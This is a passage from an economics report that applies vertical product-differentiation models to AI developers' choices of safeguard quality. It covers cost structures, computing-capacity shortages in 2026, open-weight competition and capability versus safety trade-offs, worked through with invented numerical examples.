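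Choi and Shin assumed that some people buy nothing. In their solution, those people are the ones whose θ is below an eighth of the highest, so there are none unless r is above 8. Wauthy found that even when r is between 8 and 8.66, the laggard does slightly better by serving everyone, an option Choi and Shin had left out. The boundaries also shift when quality costs money to develop. *A Note on Market Coverage in Vertical Differentiation Models with Fixed Costs* (Liao, 2008) finds that, with one common form of that cost, some people already buy nothing when r is about 4.7.

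Buyers can also become more alike without any change in the highest and lowest θ, if more of them have tastes near the middle. In their 2005 paper, Benassi and colleagues keep θ between 0 and 1 but gradually move buyers from the ends towards the centre. The laggard's quality stays at 4/7 of the leader's at first, then drops to about 0.50 when the distribution is a triangle. Their later study of distributions other than the uniform includes a family of bell-shaped curves. As these get narrower, the laggard's quality falls from 0.51 of the leader's to 0.46 and then 0.42, and the leader's profit rises from 10 times the laggard's to 17 times, compared with 7 times when tastes are evenly spread. For a curve that resembles real income distributions, the laggard's quality stays close to half the leader's however concentrated the buyers are, at least in the three cases they computed. The gap is therefore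 large even when tastes are not evenly spread, though the laggard's quality may no longer be exactly 4/7 of the leader's.

### As different as possible

Jean Tirole's textbook *The Theory of Industrial Organization* (1988) contains a more extreme result, called maximal differentiation, in which the laggard chooses the lowest quality available. Tirole assumes that everyone buys and that firms choose quality from a range with a lower limit. As long as the least interested buyer would pay more than the laggard charges, the laggard's profit is proportional to the quality gap between the products, so it makes that gap as wide as it can.

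Wauthy showed that the laggard chooses the lowest quality allowed, producing maximal differentiation, only if that lower limit is high enough. With r equal to 4 and the leader's quality at 1, a laggard that may not go below 0.6 chooses 0.6. If it may go as low as zero, it chooses 0.4, because at any lower quality it would have to lower its price to keep its least interested customers.

That special case may describe AI safeguards better than the 4/7 rule does. In the basic model, a product of quality zero is worthless, which limits how far the laggard will lower its quality. But a language model without safeguards can still write code and answer questions. Suppose all buyers value those abilities equally, and each will pay up to θ times the quality of the safeguards on top, where θ is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across buyers. The leader's safeguards have quality 1 and the laggard's have quality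 s. If the abilities are valuable enough that everyone buys, the laggard charges (1 − s)/3, sells to a third of buyers and earns (1 − s)/9, so it earns most with no safeguards at all. Everyone will buy in that case if the abilities are worth at least a third of what the keenest buyer would pay for the leader's safeguards.

If everyone values the abilities alone at least as much as the keenest buyer values full safeguards, a lone leader would set a price at which everybody bought its model. The laggard would therefore bring no new people into the market, and its third of the users would all be people who would otherwise have had a model with strong safeguards.

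## When higher quality costs more to develop or to supply

Even when higher quality costs nothing, the trailing firm chooses only about four sevenths of the leader's quality. In practice, quality costs money, and whether a firm pays for it once in development or again with each unit affects both the size of the gap and which firm earns more. Lawyers pay for a long education once and can then advise any number of clients, so Alvisi (2000), in *Quality Choice, Fixed Costs and Equilibrium in Models of Vertical Differentiation*, treats the cost of quality in professional services as a development cost. A restaurant that buys better ingredients has a higher unit cost because it pays more for every meal. Motta (1993), in *Endogenous Quality Choice*, analysed both kinds of cost and found that the two firms choose different qualities in either case.

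### Development cost

Suppose that developing a product of quality s costs s²/2, so each improvement costs more than the last. Supplying a customer costs nothing, and θ is again spread evenly from 0 to 1. For any two qualities, the development cost leaves prices the same as before, but each firm now stops improving its product once a further small improvement would cost as much as it adds to revenue.

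Let x be the laggard's quality as a fraction of the leader's. The revenue formulas for free quality show how much each firm takes in from one more unit of quality:

Leader: 4(4 − 3x + 2x²)/(4 − x)³

Laggard: (4 − 7x)/(4 − x)³

When development costs s²/2, one more unit costs a firm about as much as the quality it already has. The leader's expression must therefore equal s_H and the laggard's must equal s_L. Dividing one by the other leaves an equation in x alone:

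8x³ − 12x² + 23x − 4 = 0

Its only solution is about 0.19. The leader's quality is then 0.253 and the laggard's 0.048, as Alvisi also found. The leader's product is 5.25 times as good, and its profit of 0.0244 is 16 times the laggard's 0.0015.

In the invented market with 2,400 buyers, the leader chooses quality 7 if development costs $1,042 × s², the same quality as in the earlier example.

| | Free quality | Costly development |
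|---|---|---|
| Leader's quality | 7 | 7 |
| Laggard's quality | 4 | 1.33 |
| Leader's price | $42 | $71.40 |
| Laggard's price | $12 | $6.80 |
| Leader's customers | 1,400 | 1,260 |
| Laggard's customers | 700 | 630 |
| People who buy nothing | 300 | 510 |
| Leader's profit | $58,800 | $38,900 |
| Laggard's profit | $8,400 | $2,430 |

A laggard with quality 4 would still take in $8,400 but would have spent about $16,700 on development. The leader can afford quality 7 because it sells twice as many units at a much higher price. If the market had twice as many buyers, both firms would double their quality, because development costs the same however many people buy the product. The laggard's quality would still be 19% of the leader's.

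These figures hold only if the highest θ is at least 4.76 times the lowest. Alvisi found that when the ratio is below 4.72, everyone buys and the laggard charges exactly what the least interested buyer will pay. When the ratio is between 4.72 and 4.76, no pair of qualities is an equilibrium.

### Why the better product still earns more

The leader in this example spends 28 times as much on development as the laggard and still earns far more. In *Strategic Choice of Quality When Quality is Costly*, Lehmann-Grube (1997) proved that the higher-quality firm earns more whenever development costs are convex, meaning that each step up in quality costs at least as much as the step before. This is true whether the firms choose their qualities at the same time or one after the other.

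When they choose together and some people buy nothing, the result follows from the formulas above. Both firms pay for quality up to the laggard's level, and only the leader pays for the rest. The leader therefore earns more if its extra revenue exceeds the cost of those extra steps. None of them costs more than the last one, and the last one costs exactly what it brings in, because that is where the leader chose to stop. So the extra steps cost at most the quality gap multiplied by what the leader takes in from its last unit of quality. If we set the leader's quality to 1 and subtract this upper limit from its revenue, we get

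8x(1 − x)²/(4 − x)³

The laggard's revenue is x(1 − x)/(4 − x)², which peaks at x = 4/7. When quality costs money, the laggard always stays below 4/7, because going higher would reduce its revenue as well as raise its costs.

The proof assumes that both firms pay the same for the same quality. A trailing AI developer may pay less, because it can copy safety methods that others have published. Suppose the laggard can wait for the leader's product and then match as much of its quality as it likes for free. The laggard chooses four sevenths of the leader's quality. If the leader expects this, it develops quality 4 instead of 7, because improving its own product also improves the laggard's, which keeps prices down. The leader earns $16,900 and the laggard $4,800. Both products are much worse than the leader's would have been without copying.

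### How the two firms respond to each other's quality

In Alvisi's model, a leader without a rival would choose a quality of 0.25, only slightly less than the 0.253 it chooses against a laggard. In the invented market, these qualities are 6.91 and 7.

A wider quality gap reduces price competition, and the leader gains most from this when the products are similar. One more unit of quality brings the leader about 0.44 in extra revenue if the laggard has almost caught up, compared with 0.253 if the laggard is at 19% of the leader's quality and 0.25 if it offers nothing. A lower-quality laggard therefore slightly weakens the leader's incentive to improve.

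The laggard's quality also affects the leader's choices. If a law forced the laggard to raise its quality from 1.33 to 2, the leader would raise its own from 7 to 7.12 and cut its price from $71 to $66. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, likewise find that a minimum standard leads both firms to improve their products, lower their prices and sell more.

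The laggard doesn't respond much to the leader either. If the leader doubled its quality to 14, the laggard would raise its own only from 1.33 to 1.52. However good the leader's product became, the laggard would never go above 1.73, because beyond that level another unit of quality would cost it more than its customers would pay. If safeguards are mainly a development cost, a leader that greatly improves its safeguards should not expect the laggard to improve its own by much.

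Alvisi also works out which qualities would be best for buyers and firms together if the firms still set their own prices. In the invented market, these qualities are 10.5 and 2.9. Both firms therefore offer too little quality, even without counting harm to anyone else.

### Unit cost

Moorthy's *Product and Price Competition in a Duopoly Model* (1988) is an early study of competition between two firms when a higher-quality product costs more per unit to make. Ecchia and Lambertini's *Market Coverage and the Existence of Equilibrium in a Vertically Differentiated Duopoly* (1998) builds on it with a cost of s² for every unit sold, where s is the product's quality.

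Suppose 1,000 buyers have values of θ spread evenly from 16 to 24, and a product of quality s costs s² dollars to make. In equilibrium, everyone buys.

| | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 13 | 7 |
| Unit cost | $169 | $49 |
| Price | $193 | $73 |
| Customers | 500 | 500 |
| Profit | $12,000 | $12,000 |

The two firms earn the same amount. In Ecchia and Lambertini's version, where the highest θ exceeds the lowest by 1 and the number of buyers is also 1, each earns 3/16.

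Shaked and Sutton's argument that the leader earns more relied on the leader being able to match the laggard's price and take all the customers. Here, matching the laggard's price of $73 would lose the leader $96 on every sale. The laggard's low unit cost therefore lets it keep half the market. If higher quality added nothing to unit cost, the laggard would have no customers, because the buyers are so alike that the highest θ is only 1.5 times the lowest.

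If every product sold at cost, a buyer would do best with a quality of θ/2, which ranges from 8 to 12 across buyers. To reduce price competition, the laggard chooses a lower quality than any of its customers would want at cost, and the leader chooses a higher quality than any of its customers would want. The best pair of qualities for buyers and firms together would be 9 and 11, so the actual gap is three times as wide as the best one. Ecchia and Lambertini note that the model closely resembles one in which two shops choose locations along a street.

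When higher quality costs more to supply, the leader responds more strongly to the laggard than when higher quality costs more to develop. For every three units the laggard lowers its quality, the leader does best to lower its own by one.

If θ starts at zero, some people buy nothing and the leader is ahead again. Ecchia and Lambertini's figures for this case can be compared with the results for free quality and for development cost:

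| | Free quality | Development cost | Unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard's quality as a share of the leader's | 57% | 19% | 49% |
| Leader's share of potential buyers | 58% | 52% | 28% |
| Laggard's share of potential buyers | 29% | 26% | 34% |
| Laggard's profit as a share of the leader's | 14% | 6% | 74% |

When higher quality costs more to supply per unit, the laggard sells more than the leader but makes less on each sale. It earns almost three quarters as much as the leader, so it gives up far less by having lower quality than it does when higher quality costs more to develop.

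Pires, Jorge and colleagues, in *Market configurations when marginal costs are quality-dependent*, work out when each case applies. Everyone buys and the firms earn the same if the highest θ is at most 1.8 times the lowest, and some people buy nothing if the highest is at least three times the lowest. Ecchia and Lambertini had concluded that no pair of qualities is an equilibrium for most ratios in between, but Pires and colleagues found equilibria there, including some in which the leader earns more than twice as much as the laggard.

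### When the laggard earns more

The equal split in the example is a coincidence of the cost formula. The leader's product has six more units of quality and costs $120 more to make, or $20 per extra unit, and the average buyer's θ is also 20. When everyone buys and tastes are evenly spread, the firms earn the same if the cost per extra unit equals the average θ. The leader earns more than the laggard if its extra quality costs less than the average buyer would pay for it, and less if the extra quality costs more than that.

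Suppose the leader's unit cost rises 7%, from $169 to $181, and both qualities stay the same. The leader now sells 417 units at a margin of $20 and earns $8,300. The laggard sells 583 units at a margin of $28 and earns $16,300, almost twice as much.

The result is just as sensitive when the firms are again free to choose their qualities. Kuhn (2000), in *Low Quality Leadership in Vertically Differentiated Duopoly*, notes that the laggard earns more if everyone buys and the unit cost is s raised to a power greater than 2. *Quality-based competition, profitability, and variable costs* examines a broad family of cost functions and finds that slight changes in their curvature can determine which firm is more profitable. Schmidt (2006), in *On the Robustness of the High-Quality Advantage under Vertical Differentiation*, adds that the laggard can also earn more if buyers value each further unit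 of quality less than the one before.

The laggard's profit also depends on how willingness to pay for quality is distributed among buyers. Schubert (2017), in *The Low‐Quality Advantage in Vertical Product Differentiation*, assumes that people who will pay little for quality outnumber those who will pay a lot, as poorer households outnumber richer ones. If unit cost rises with quality, the laggard then has both the larger market share and the higher profit. But Schubert assumes that everyone buys. When Niem (2019), in *A note on the low‐quality advantage in vertical product differentiation*, lets people choose not to buy, the laggard's advantage disappears.

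In Kuhn's own model, the laggard has an advantage even when some people buy nothing. As in the earlier example of a language model without safeguards, every buyer gets the same basic benefit from the product, and buyers differ only in what they will pay for extra quality. Kuhn mentions product safety as one such quality.

In this model each unit of quality adds a fixed amount c to the unit cost, and the basic benefit is worth u. The laggard earns more if

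θ_max < c + u/√(s_H × s_L)

Suppose there are 1,000 potential buyers with θ spread evenly from zero to some maximum. The basic benefit is worth $8, each unit of quality costs $5, and firms can choose any quality from 2 to 4. For each maximum in the table, one firm chooses quality 4 and the other chooses quality 2.

| Highest θ | Leader's sales | Laggard's sales | Leader's profit | Laggard's profit |
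|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7 | 245 | 408 | $840 | $1,166 |
| $10 | 343 | 371 | $2,351 | $1,380 |
| $12 | 381 | 357 | $3,483 | $1,531 |

When nobody will pay much for quality, the laggard leads in both sales and profit. As buyers come to care more, it loses its lead in profit first and then its lead in sales. In the middle row, as in many real markets, the expensive brand has fewer customers than its cheaper rival but makes more money.

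Kuhn shows that the laggard needs a lower unit cost as well as the basic benefit. Otherwise, the leader could match its price and take its customers. When the laggard is the more profitable firm, a slightly stricter minimum standard reduces both firms' profits. It also reduces the total benefit to buyers and firms, although this total leaves out any harm to other people.

### What safeguards cost an AI developer

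Training a model to refuse dangerous requests and paying experts to test it before release are development costs. Filters that check every question and answer, and staff who review suspicious accounts, are unit costs because more use means more to check.

A delayed release is harder to classify. It happens once per model, like other development costs, but the developer loses the revenue it would have earned in the meantime. A three-month delay therefore costs more for a developer with many customers than for one with few. The leading developer also risks being overtaken while it waits.

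Anthropic has published figures for one kind of filter, which blocks attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous help, for example with chemical weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the filters increased the computation needed to answer queries by 23.7%, and the model refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the filters added only about 1%, mostly because a check that needs little computation ran on everything and a more demanding one ran only on exchanges that looked suspicious.

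Suppose it costs a developer $10 a month to answer a typical customer's questions. The 2025 filters would add $2.37 to that, and the 2026 filters about 10 cents. If everyone buys and the laggard has no filters, the leader earns more than the laggard as long as the average customer would pay more for the protection than the filters add to the cost. This condition is much easier to meet at 10 cents than at $2.37. But customers may not be willing to pay even 10 cents for filters that mainly protect other people. If customers would rather do without the filters, reducing their cost would not help the leader.

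Anthropic's researchers cut the computing overhead of their filters from 23.7% to 1% by doing more work in advance so that each query would need less. This replaced a unit cost with a development cost, so the development-cost model now seems the better guide for filters of this kind. That model predicts a wide gap in quality and a leader that earns much more than the laggard, provided customers value the safeguards at all. The lower overhead also gives a laggard less reason to drop filters it already has, since doing so would save only about 1% of its computing costs.

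These figures come from one company and cover one type of misuse. Other safeguards may cost more to run. For example, if a second model has to check each step of an AI agent's long task, the extra computation could be much more than 1%, and the unit-cost model would fit better.

According to Kuhn, Lehmann-Grube considers unit costs irrelevant to these models because they do not commit a firm to any particular quality. A restaurant, for example, can switch to cheaper ingredients the next day. Kuhn replies that a firm may be committed if it has bought a machine that works only with expensive materials. AI filters seem more like the ingredients, because a developer can quickly add or remove them.

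A developer that releases open weights pays for training and testing, but not for filtering the queries of people who run the model on their own computers. If a cloud company hosts the model, that company decides whether to filter queries and pays for any filters. The developer therefore saves nothing per query by omitting filters, so its choice of safeguards depends mostly on development costs.

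## Scarce capacity and a third competitor

The results so far assume that two firms compete by cutting prices. But a price cut pays only if the firm can serve the customers it wins, and in 2026 at least one leading AI developer was struggling to serve the customers it already had. AI also has many more than two developers. Either difference can remove the trailing firm's reason to keep its quality well below the leader's.

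### When firms choose quantities

Cournot's owners of mineral springs did not set prices. Each decided how much water to bring to market, and the price settled at the level where all of it sold. The same idea works for products of unequal quality. As before, let the leader's quality and the highest θ both be 1, let the laggard's quality be s, and let quality cost nothing. The firms bring q_H and q_L to market, measured as shares of all potential buyers. The keenest buyers take the better product, the next keenest take the other one, and the prices are

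p_H = 1 − q_H − s × q_L

p_L = s × (1 − q_H − q_L)

Each firm chooses the quantity that earns it the most, given the other's quantity. The leader then sells (2 − s)/(4 − s), the laggard sells 1/(4 − s), and their profits are

R_H = (2 − s)²/(4 − s)²

R_L = s/(4 − s)²

The laggard's profit keeps rising as s increases to 1. It is about 0.049 when the laggard has four sevenths of the leader's quality and 1/9, or about 0.111, when it matches the leader. The figures below are for the invented market with 2,400 buyers and a leader of quality 7.

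| | Laggard at 4, firms set prices | Laggard at 4, firms set quantities | Laggard at 7, firms set quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's price | $42 | $70 | $56 |
| Laggard's price | $12 | $28 | $56 |
| Leader's customers | 1,400 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Laggard's customers | 700 | 700 | 800 |
| Leader's profit | $58,800 | $70,000 | $44,800 |
| Laggard's profit | $8,400 | $19,600 | $44,800 |

At quality 4, the laggard has 700 customers whether the firms set prices or quantities, but it can charge more than twice as much when they set quantities, because the leader sells 400 fewer units. If the laggard matches the leader's quality of 7 when the firms set quantities, the leader loses $25,200, but does best to sell a little less rather than start a price war. When the firms set prices, the laggard earns nothing by matching the leader's quality.

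Once quality costs money, a gap reappears even when firms compete on quantity. Motta found this with either kind of cost, though the gap is smaller than under price competition. Earlier economists had found that firms competing on quantity choose identical qualities. In *Equilibrium Vertical Differentiation in a Bertrand Model with Capacity Precommitment*, Boccard and Wauthy (2010) give the size of the gap when development cost rises with the square of quality. The leader's product is 2.79 times as good as the laggard's if the firms set quantities, and 5.25 times as good if they set prices. In the invented market, setting quantities instead of prices leaves the leader's quality at about 7 and raises the laggard's from 1.33 to about 2.5.

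With a development cost, price competition can give the two firms a higher combined profit than quantity competition, as Motta also found. Here they earn about $41,300 when they set prices and $35,300 when they set quantities, because the fear of a price war leads them to choose qualities that are further apart. The leader gets all of that gain, while the laggard's profit falls from about $4,300 under quantity competition to $2,430 under price competition.

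The ratio of 2.79 applies when only cost limits quality. If there is also a technical ceiling, the laggard may catch up with the leader there. Boccard and Wauthy's formulas imply that both firms reach the ceiling, and sell identical products, as long as reaching it costs each firm no more than about four fifths of the revenue it then earns.

### Capacity first, price second

Cournot's model of quantity competition can also describe firms that set prices, as most firms do. Kreps and Scheinkman showed this in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes* (1983). In their model, two firms with identical products first build capacity, then see each other's capacity and set their prices. The outcome is the same as in Cournot's model.

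Suppose both firms in the invented market have quality 7, have built capacity for 800 customers each, and charge $56. A firm that cut its price to $50 would attract more buyers but could not serve them, so it would earn $6 less on each of its 800 sales. If it charged $60, about 743 people would still buy from it after its rival had sold out, and it would earn slightly less than before. Neither firm gains by changing its price. If each could serve all 2,400 buyers, the price war would start again.

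Kreps and Scheinkman thought it "witless to argue in the abstract" about whether Cournot or Bertrand was right, because the answer depends on what firms decide first and what they know at the time. They did not claim to describe any particular industry.

Boccard and Wauthy added a first stage in which firms choose quality, before they choose capacity and then price. Capacity costs almost nothing, but serving a customer beyond capacity costs as much as the keenest buyer would pay for the best product, so no firm wants to do it. If the qualities differ, the firms build just enough capacity to reproduce the quantity-setting outcome. With qualities of 7 and 4, the leader builds capacity for 1,000 customers instead of the 1,400 it would serve in a price contest. The laggard therefore faces weaker competition, and its profit rises with its own quality until the two products are the same. Boccard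 and Wauthy conclude that when quality is free, the firms choose the same quality in any equilibrium. That quality is at least 95% of the best available.

They may then earn even more than Cournot's model predicts. In one equilibrium, each firm builds capacity for 600 customers, charges the monopoly price of $84 and earns $50,400. Neither builds more, because each expects that doing so would start a price war. The firms also end up with identical products if they choose capacity before quality. That order may better describe an AI developer that signs data-centre contracts years before it trains the models that will run there.

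The weak point in Boccard and Wauthy's model is the assumption that firms must serve every customer at the price they have named, which rules out waiting lists and usage limits. They note that carmakers tend to avoid rationing customers and would rather pay for extra production. Kreps and Scheinkman do let firms sell out, but the firms' products are identical from the start. Boccard and Wauthy suspect that their result would still hold if firms could turn customers away, but they do not prove it.

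### The shortage of computing power in 2026

Like the firms in these models, AI developers often have to buy capacity before they know how much their customers will want (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026). Anthropic bought too little computing capacity, and by April its paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported that the outages were driving some business customers to competitors. Anthropic then began counting usage during the busiest hours more heavily against subscribers' limits, according to Alderson's *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (2026).

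These are all ways of rationing, which Boccard and Wauthy's model excludes. Developers also ration less visibly. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* gives the example of Anthropic making a smaller, less powerful model the default. Rationing probably gives a laggard more reason to match the leader. The customers the leader turns away wanted its product and were willing to pay for it, so a rival with a similar product is best placed to win them.

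The shortage did not affect all developers equally. In a survey by the research firm Futurum, which Nick Patience reported on in November, 62% of companies using Anthropic's Claude said that limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. But the question covered plan allowances as well as real shortages, and a developer with idle servers might still set a low allowance to make heavy users pay more. xAI, by contrast, had enough spare capacity to rent large amounts to Anthropic and Google, and a rival with idle servers can still start a price war.

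A developer's capacity for serving customers is not really fixed either. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year, less than a third of it on serving customers. If the share was 30%, moving 10% of the total from research to serving customers would have increased customer capacity by a third. A developer can also rent more computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not belong to the leading developers, and Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues that money is unlikely to be the first thing that limits them. Extra capacity may still be expensive or slow to arrive. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said that a developer short of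 capacity must limit usage, delay new customers or pay more elsewhere.

By the end of November the shortage seemed to be easing. *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reported that Anthropic was handing back rented chips and that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had cut its rental price for one type of chip by more than a quarter. Brokers suggested in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* that some developers had committed to too much capacity. The capacity models therefore fit parts of the AI market in early 2026 fairly well, but they look like a poor guide to a period of spare capacity.

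A capacity shortage affects safeguards in two opposite ways while it lasts. A leader with full servers has little reason to cut prices when a rival improves, so a laggard risks less by matching the leader's safeguards. But safeguards that use computing power become more expensive, because they take up capacity the developer could have sold.

In the earlier example of a customer who uses $10 of computing power a month, Anthropic's 2025 filters cost $2.37 and its 2026 filters about 10 cents. Suppose the customer pays $25 and the servers are full. With the 2025 filters, the developer can serve 19% fewer customers, so it loses $4.79 in revenue for each customer it had before. With the 2026 filters, it loses about 25 cents. A developer short of capacity therefore has a good reason to make its filters more efficient and, if it has not managed to, a strong temptation to switch them off.

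### Three firms where there is room for two

In Shaked and Sutton's model, the trailing firm is safe in its low-quality position because no other firm can enter the market. When they allowed more firms to enter, that position disappeared.

The proof uses the same range of incomes as before, with the highest, b, between two and four times the lowest, a. A firm with no unit cost gains by cutting its price until it serves more than half of the incomes between zero and its richest customer's income. The income that divides the best product's customers from the second-best's is therefore less than half of b. The next dividing income is less than half of that, so it is below a quarter of b. Because b is less than 4a, this is below a, and nobody is poor enough to want the third product. In the example with incomes from $600 to $1,800, the first dividing income must be below $900 and the next below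 $450, which is less than anyone earns.

No firm wants to have the lowest quality of the three, so each tries to move up. Suppose two firms have qualities 3 and 1.5, and a newcomer enters at 2. The newcomer earns $20,000, and the firm at 1.5 loses all its customers. If that firm then moves to 2.4, it earns $10,000 and the newcomer earns nothing. Each such move is profitable for the firm that makes it but reduces the profit left to compete for.

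According to Shaked and Sutton's Proposition 2, the only stable outcome is for at least two firms to offer the best possible quality. Those firms then have to charge nothing, so buyers get the best product free and no firm earns anything, however many are in the market.

Proposition 3 adds the decision to enter. If entering costs even one dollar, a third firm would expect to earn nothing and lose its dollar, so it stays out. Exactly two firms enter, choose different qualities and make a profit. The low-quality position therefore survives only because potential competitors expect to lose money by entering. A firm that enters for some other reason, such as a government's wish to have a national AI developer, could eliminate every firm's profit.

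If incomes vary more widely, more firms can survive. Since each dividing income is less than half the one above it, three firms can survive only if the richest buyer's income is more than four times the poorest's, four only if it is more than eight times, and so on. If it were a hundred times, there would be room for at most seven. Shaked and Sutton could not work out which qualities firms would choose when there is room for more than two.

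### When the least interested buyer values quality at nothing

In the invented market, θ starts at zero, so there is no such limit. A newcomer can always find someone who will pay a little for a product worse than any on sale, but it may prefer to enter with higher quality than the laggard. The table shows what the three firms would earn at fixed qualities if quality is free and they compete on price.

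| | Leader, quality 7 | Laggard, quality 4 | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No newcomer | $58,800 | $8,400 | – |
| Newcomer at 2 | $54,300 | $6,300 | $480 |
| Newcomer at 5 | $35,300 | $520 | $3,900 |

The newcomer earns about eight times as much at quality 5 as at quality 2, and at 5 it takes almost all of the laggard's profit. Four sevenths of the leader's quality is the laggard's best choice against one rival, but it leaves a wide gap that another firm can enter. A laggard that expected a newcomer would have a reason to choose a higher quality from the start.

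### Natural oligopoly

In most markets, more firms can survive as the market grows or as the cost of entry falls. In a later paper, Shaked and Sutton identify markets where this does not happen, which they call natural oligopolies. In these markets, only a limited number of firms can charge more than unit cost, and that limit does not rise when the market grows or development becomes cheaper.

The number of firms has a ceiling if all buyers would rank the products in the same order when everything sold at unit cost. This ceiling depends on buyers' tastes and incomes and, as Shaked and Sutton stress, not on the qualities that firms offer. If buyers would disagree, new firms can keep entering between existing ones, as shops can along a street. There is also no ceiling if some buyer would be indifferent between the products at cost, as a buyer with a θ of zero is when all of them are free. *Natural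 Oligopoly with an Unlimited Number of Firms* models a case of this sort, in which willingness to pay varies so much that the number of firms grows with the market.

Constantatos and Perrakis (1995) point out in *Différenciation verticale et structure du marché*, a review of this literature, that the ceiling means a high-quality producer can often drive out a low-quality one without ever selling below cost. The low-quality firm cannot survive by charging less, because even at cost its product is a worse bargain for every buyer.

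Shaked and Sutton expected natural oligopolies in industries where better products come mainly from research and unit costs rise slowly with quality. AI seems to meet the first condition, since most of Anthropic's spending on computing goes to research and development. The second is less certain, because larger models usually cost more to run. A bank that uses AI to write software may pay thousands of times as much as a student who wants help with an essay, and such large differences between buyers would by themselves leave room for many firms.

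### Several leaders and many hosts

Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini compete for many of the same business customers. Taken literally, Proposition 2 implies that their prices should fall to the cost of serving those customers, with nothing left to pay for research. Investors do not seem to expect that, since according to Patience they valued Anthropic at nearly $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November.

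One explanation is that buyers see differences among the three, so each has some buyers who prefer it at the same price. Limited capacity may be another. If three firms with quality 7 set quantities in the invented market, each serves 600 customers at $42 and earns $25,200. That is less than the $44,800 each would earn if there were only two firms, but three times what a laggard earns with quality 4 when two firms compete on price. Under either explanation, several developers could offer equally strong safeguards and still make money.

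Open-weight models create a different kind of crowding below the top of the market. Any company with enough servers can run the same model and sell access to it, so buyers have little reason to pay one host more than another. Shaked and Sutton's theory allows any number of firms to sell an identical product at a price equal to its unit cost, while a few others sell better products at a profit.

Suppose the product of quality 4 in the invented market is an open-weight model that several hosts offer and that costs nothing to run. Its price falls to zero, so the hosts earn nothing from it. The leader's best price is then $36, at which it keeps 1,200 customers and earns $43,200. The other 1,200 people use the open-weight model, compared with 700 who bought it when one firm sold it for $12. If each of its users causes three units of harm to others and each of the leader's customers causes one,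 as in the earlier example, total harm rises from 3,500 units to 4,800.

To make a profit, the laggard now has to offer something better than the free model. Buyers will pay only for the improvement over the free model, so the four-sevenths rule applies to the gap in quality between the free model and the leader. The laggard's best quality is 4 plus four sevenths of the 3-point gap, or about 5.7, which is 82% of the leader's quality instead of 57%. At that quality it earns only $3,600, less than half what it earned before.

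If buyers valued safeguards, competition from free models with weak safeguards would therefore push a trailing commercial developer to offer stronger ones than it would if it competed only with the leader. If buyers care only about capability, that competition pushes the developer to offer a more capable model instead, and it has no reason to offer better safeguards than the free models have.

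## Capability and safety as two separate qualities

In the economic models so far, a product has a single level of quality. An AI model has at least two qualities, because buyers may care both about what it can do and about how well it is safeguarded. A developer that trails in capability already sells an inferior product, so it may not need weaker safeguards to avoid a price war. Whether it needs them depends partly on how far behind it is in capability.

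### A close laggard and a distant one

This report's own example, which uses invented numbers, defines overall quality as capability plus safety. The leader has a capability of 0.7 and a safety of 0.3, so its overall quality is 1. The laggard cannot change its capability but can choose any safety from 0 to 0.3 at no cost. As in the four-sevenths calculation, θ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, some people buy nothing, and a laggard with overall quality s earns s(1 − s)/(4 − s)². The table's last two columns convert the profits to the invented market with 2,400 buyers, where the leader's overall quality is 7.

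| Laggard's capability | Laggard's safety | Overall quality | Laggard's profit | In the invented market | Leader's profit there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.005 | $2,060 | $8,670 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.020 | $8,170 | $50,300 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.021 | $8,370 | $55,800 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.015 | $6,180 | $82,500 |

The laggard with capability 0.65 earns four times as much if it drops safety. If it matched the leader's safety, the two products would be almost the same, and the leader would charge $5.51 instead of $35.10. The laggard with capability 0.3 is far enough behind that it can match the leader's safety without starting a price war. Dropping safety would only make its product worse, forcing it to cut its price from $11.86 to $9.54.

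Both laggards want an overall quality of about 0.57, four sevenths of the leader's, and can adjust only their safety to reach it. A laggard therefore chooses no safety if its capability is above 0.57 (82% of the leader's capability), full safety if its capability is below 0.27, and partial safety if it is in between.

The close laggard has a stronger incentive to drop its safeguards than the distant laggard, and would do so even if they were free. The distant laggard gains only about $2,190 from full safety, so it would drop its safeguards if they cost more than that to develop.

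These numbers measure what buyers will pay for, so a developer eight months behind on benchmarks could resemble either laggard. If most customers use AI for tasks that last year's models already did well, eight months may be a small gap.

### Buyers who want one quality more than the other

Some buyers will pay a lot for capability or for safety, but not for both. A school might want a very safe model and need little capability, while a programmer might want the reverse. Adding capability and safety together leaves these buyers out, because it assumes that anyone who will pay a lot for one will also pay a lot for the other.

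In *Product and Price Competition in a Two-Dimensional Vertical Differentiation Model* (Vandenbosch and Weinberg, 1995), each buyer has a separate taste for each of two qualities. Both tastes are spread evenly across buyers and are independent of each other. Two firms choose their qualities from a limited range and then set prices. They often end up as far apart as possible in one quality and equal in the other.

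The example can be changed along these lines. Suppose every model has a basic value that is the same for all buyers and high enough that everyone buys one. Tastes for capability and for safety each run from 0 to 1. Let a be the leader's advantage in capability and b its advantage in safety. The laggard's profit is

- (2a − b)²/(36a) if b is at most half of a
- √(ab/2)/8 if b is between half of a and twice a
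- (2b − a)²/(36b) if b is more than twice a

If the laggard matches the leader's safety, b is zero and the laggard earns a/9. As it lowers its safety, its profit first falls, then rises once b is more than half of a. The laggard therefore chooses either full safety or none. Dropping safety is more profitable only if the resulting safety gap is at least 1.58 times the capability gap. Here the safety gap is at most 0.3, so a laggard drops safety if its capability is above 0.51.

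| Assumptions | Capability 0.65, full safety | Capability 0.65, no safety | Capability 0.3, full safety | Capability 0.3, no safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
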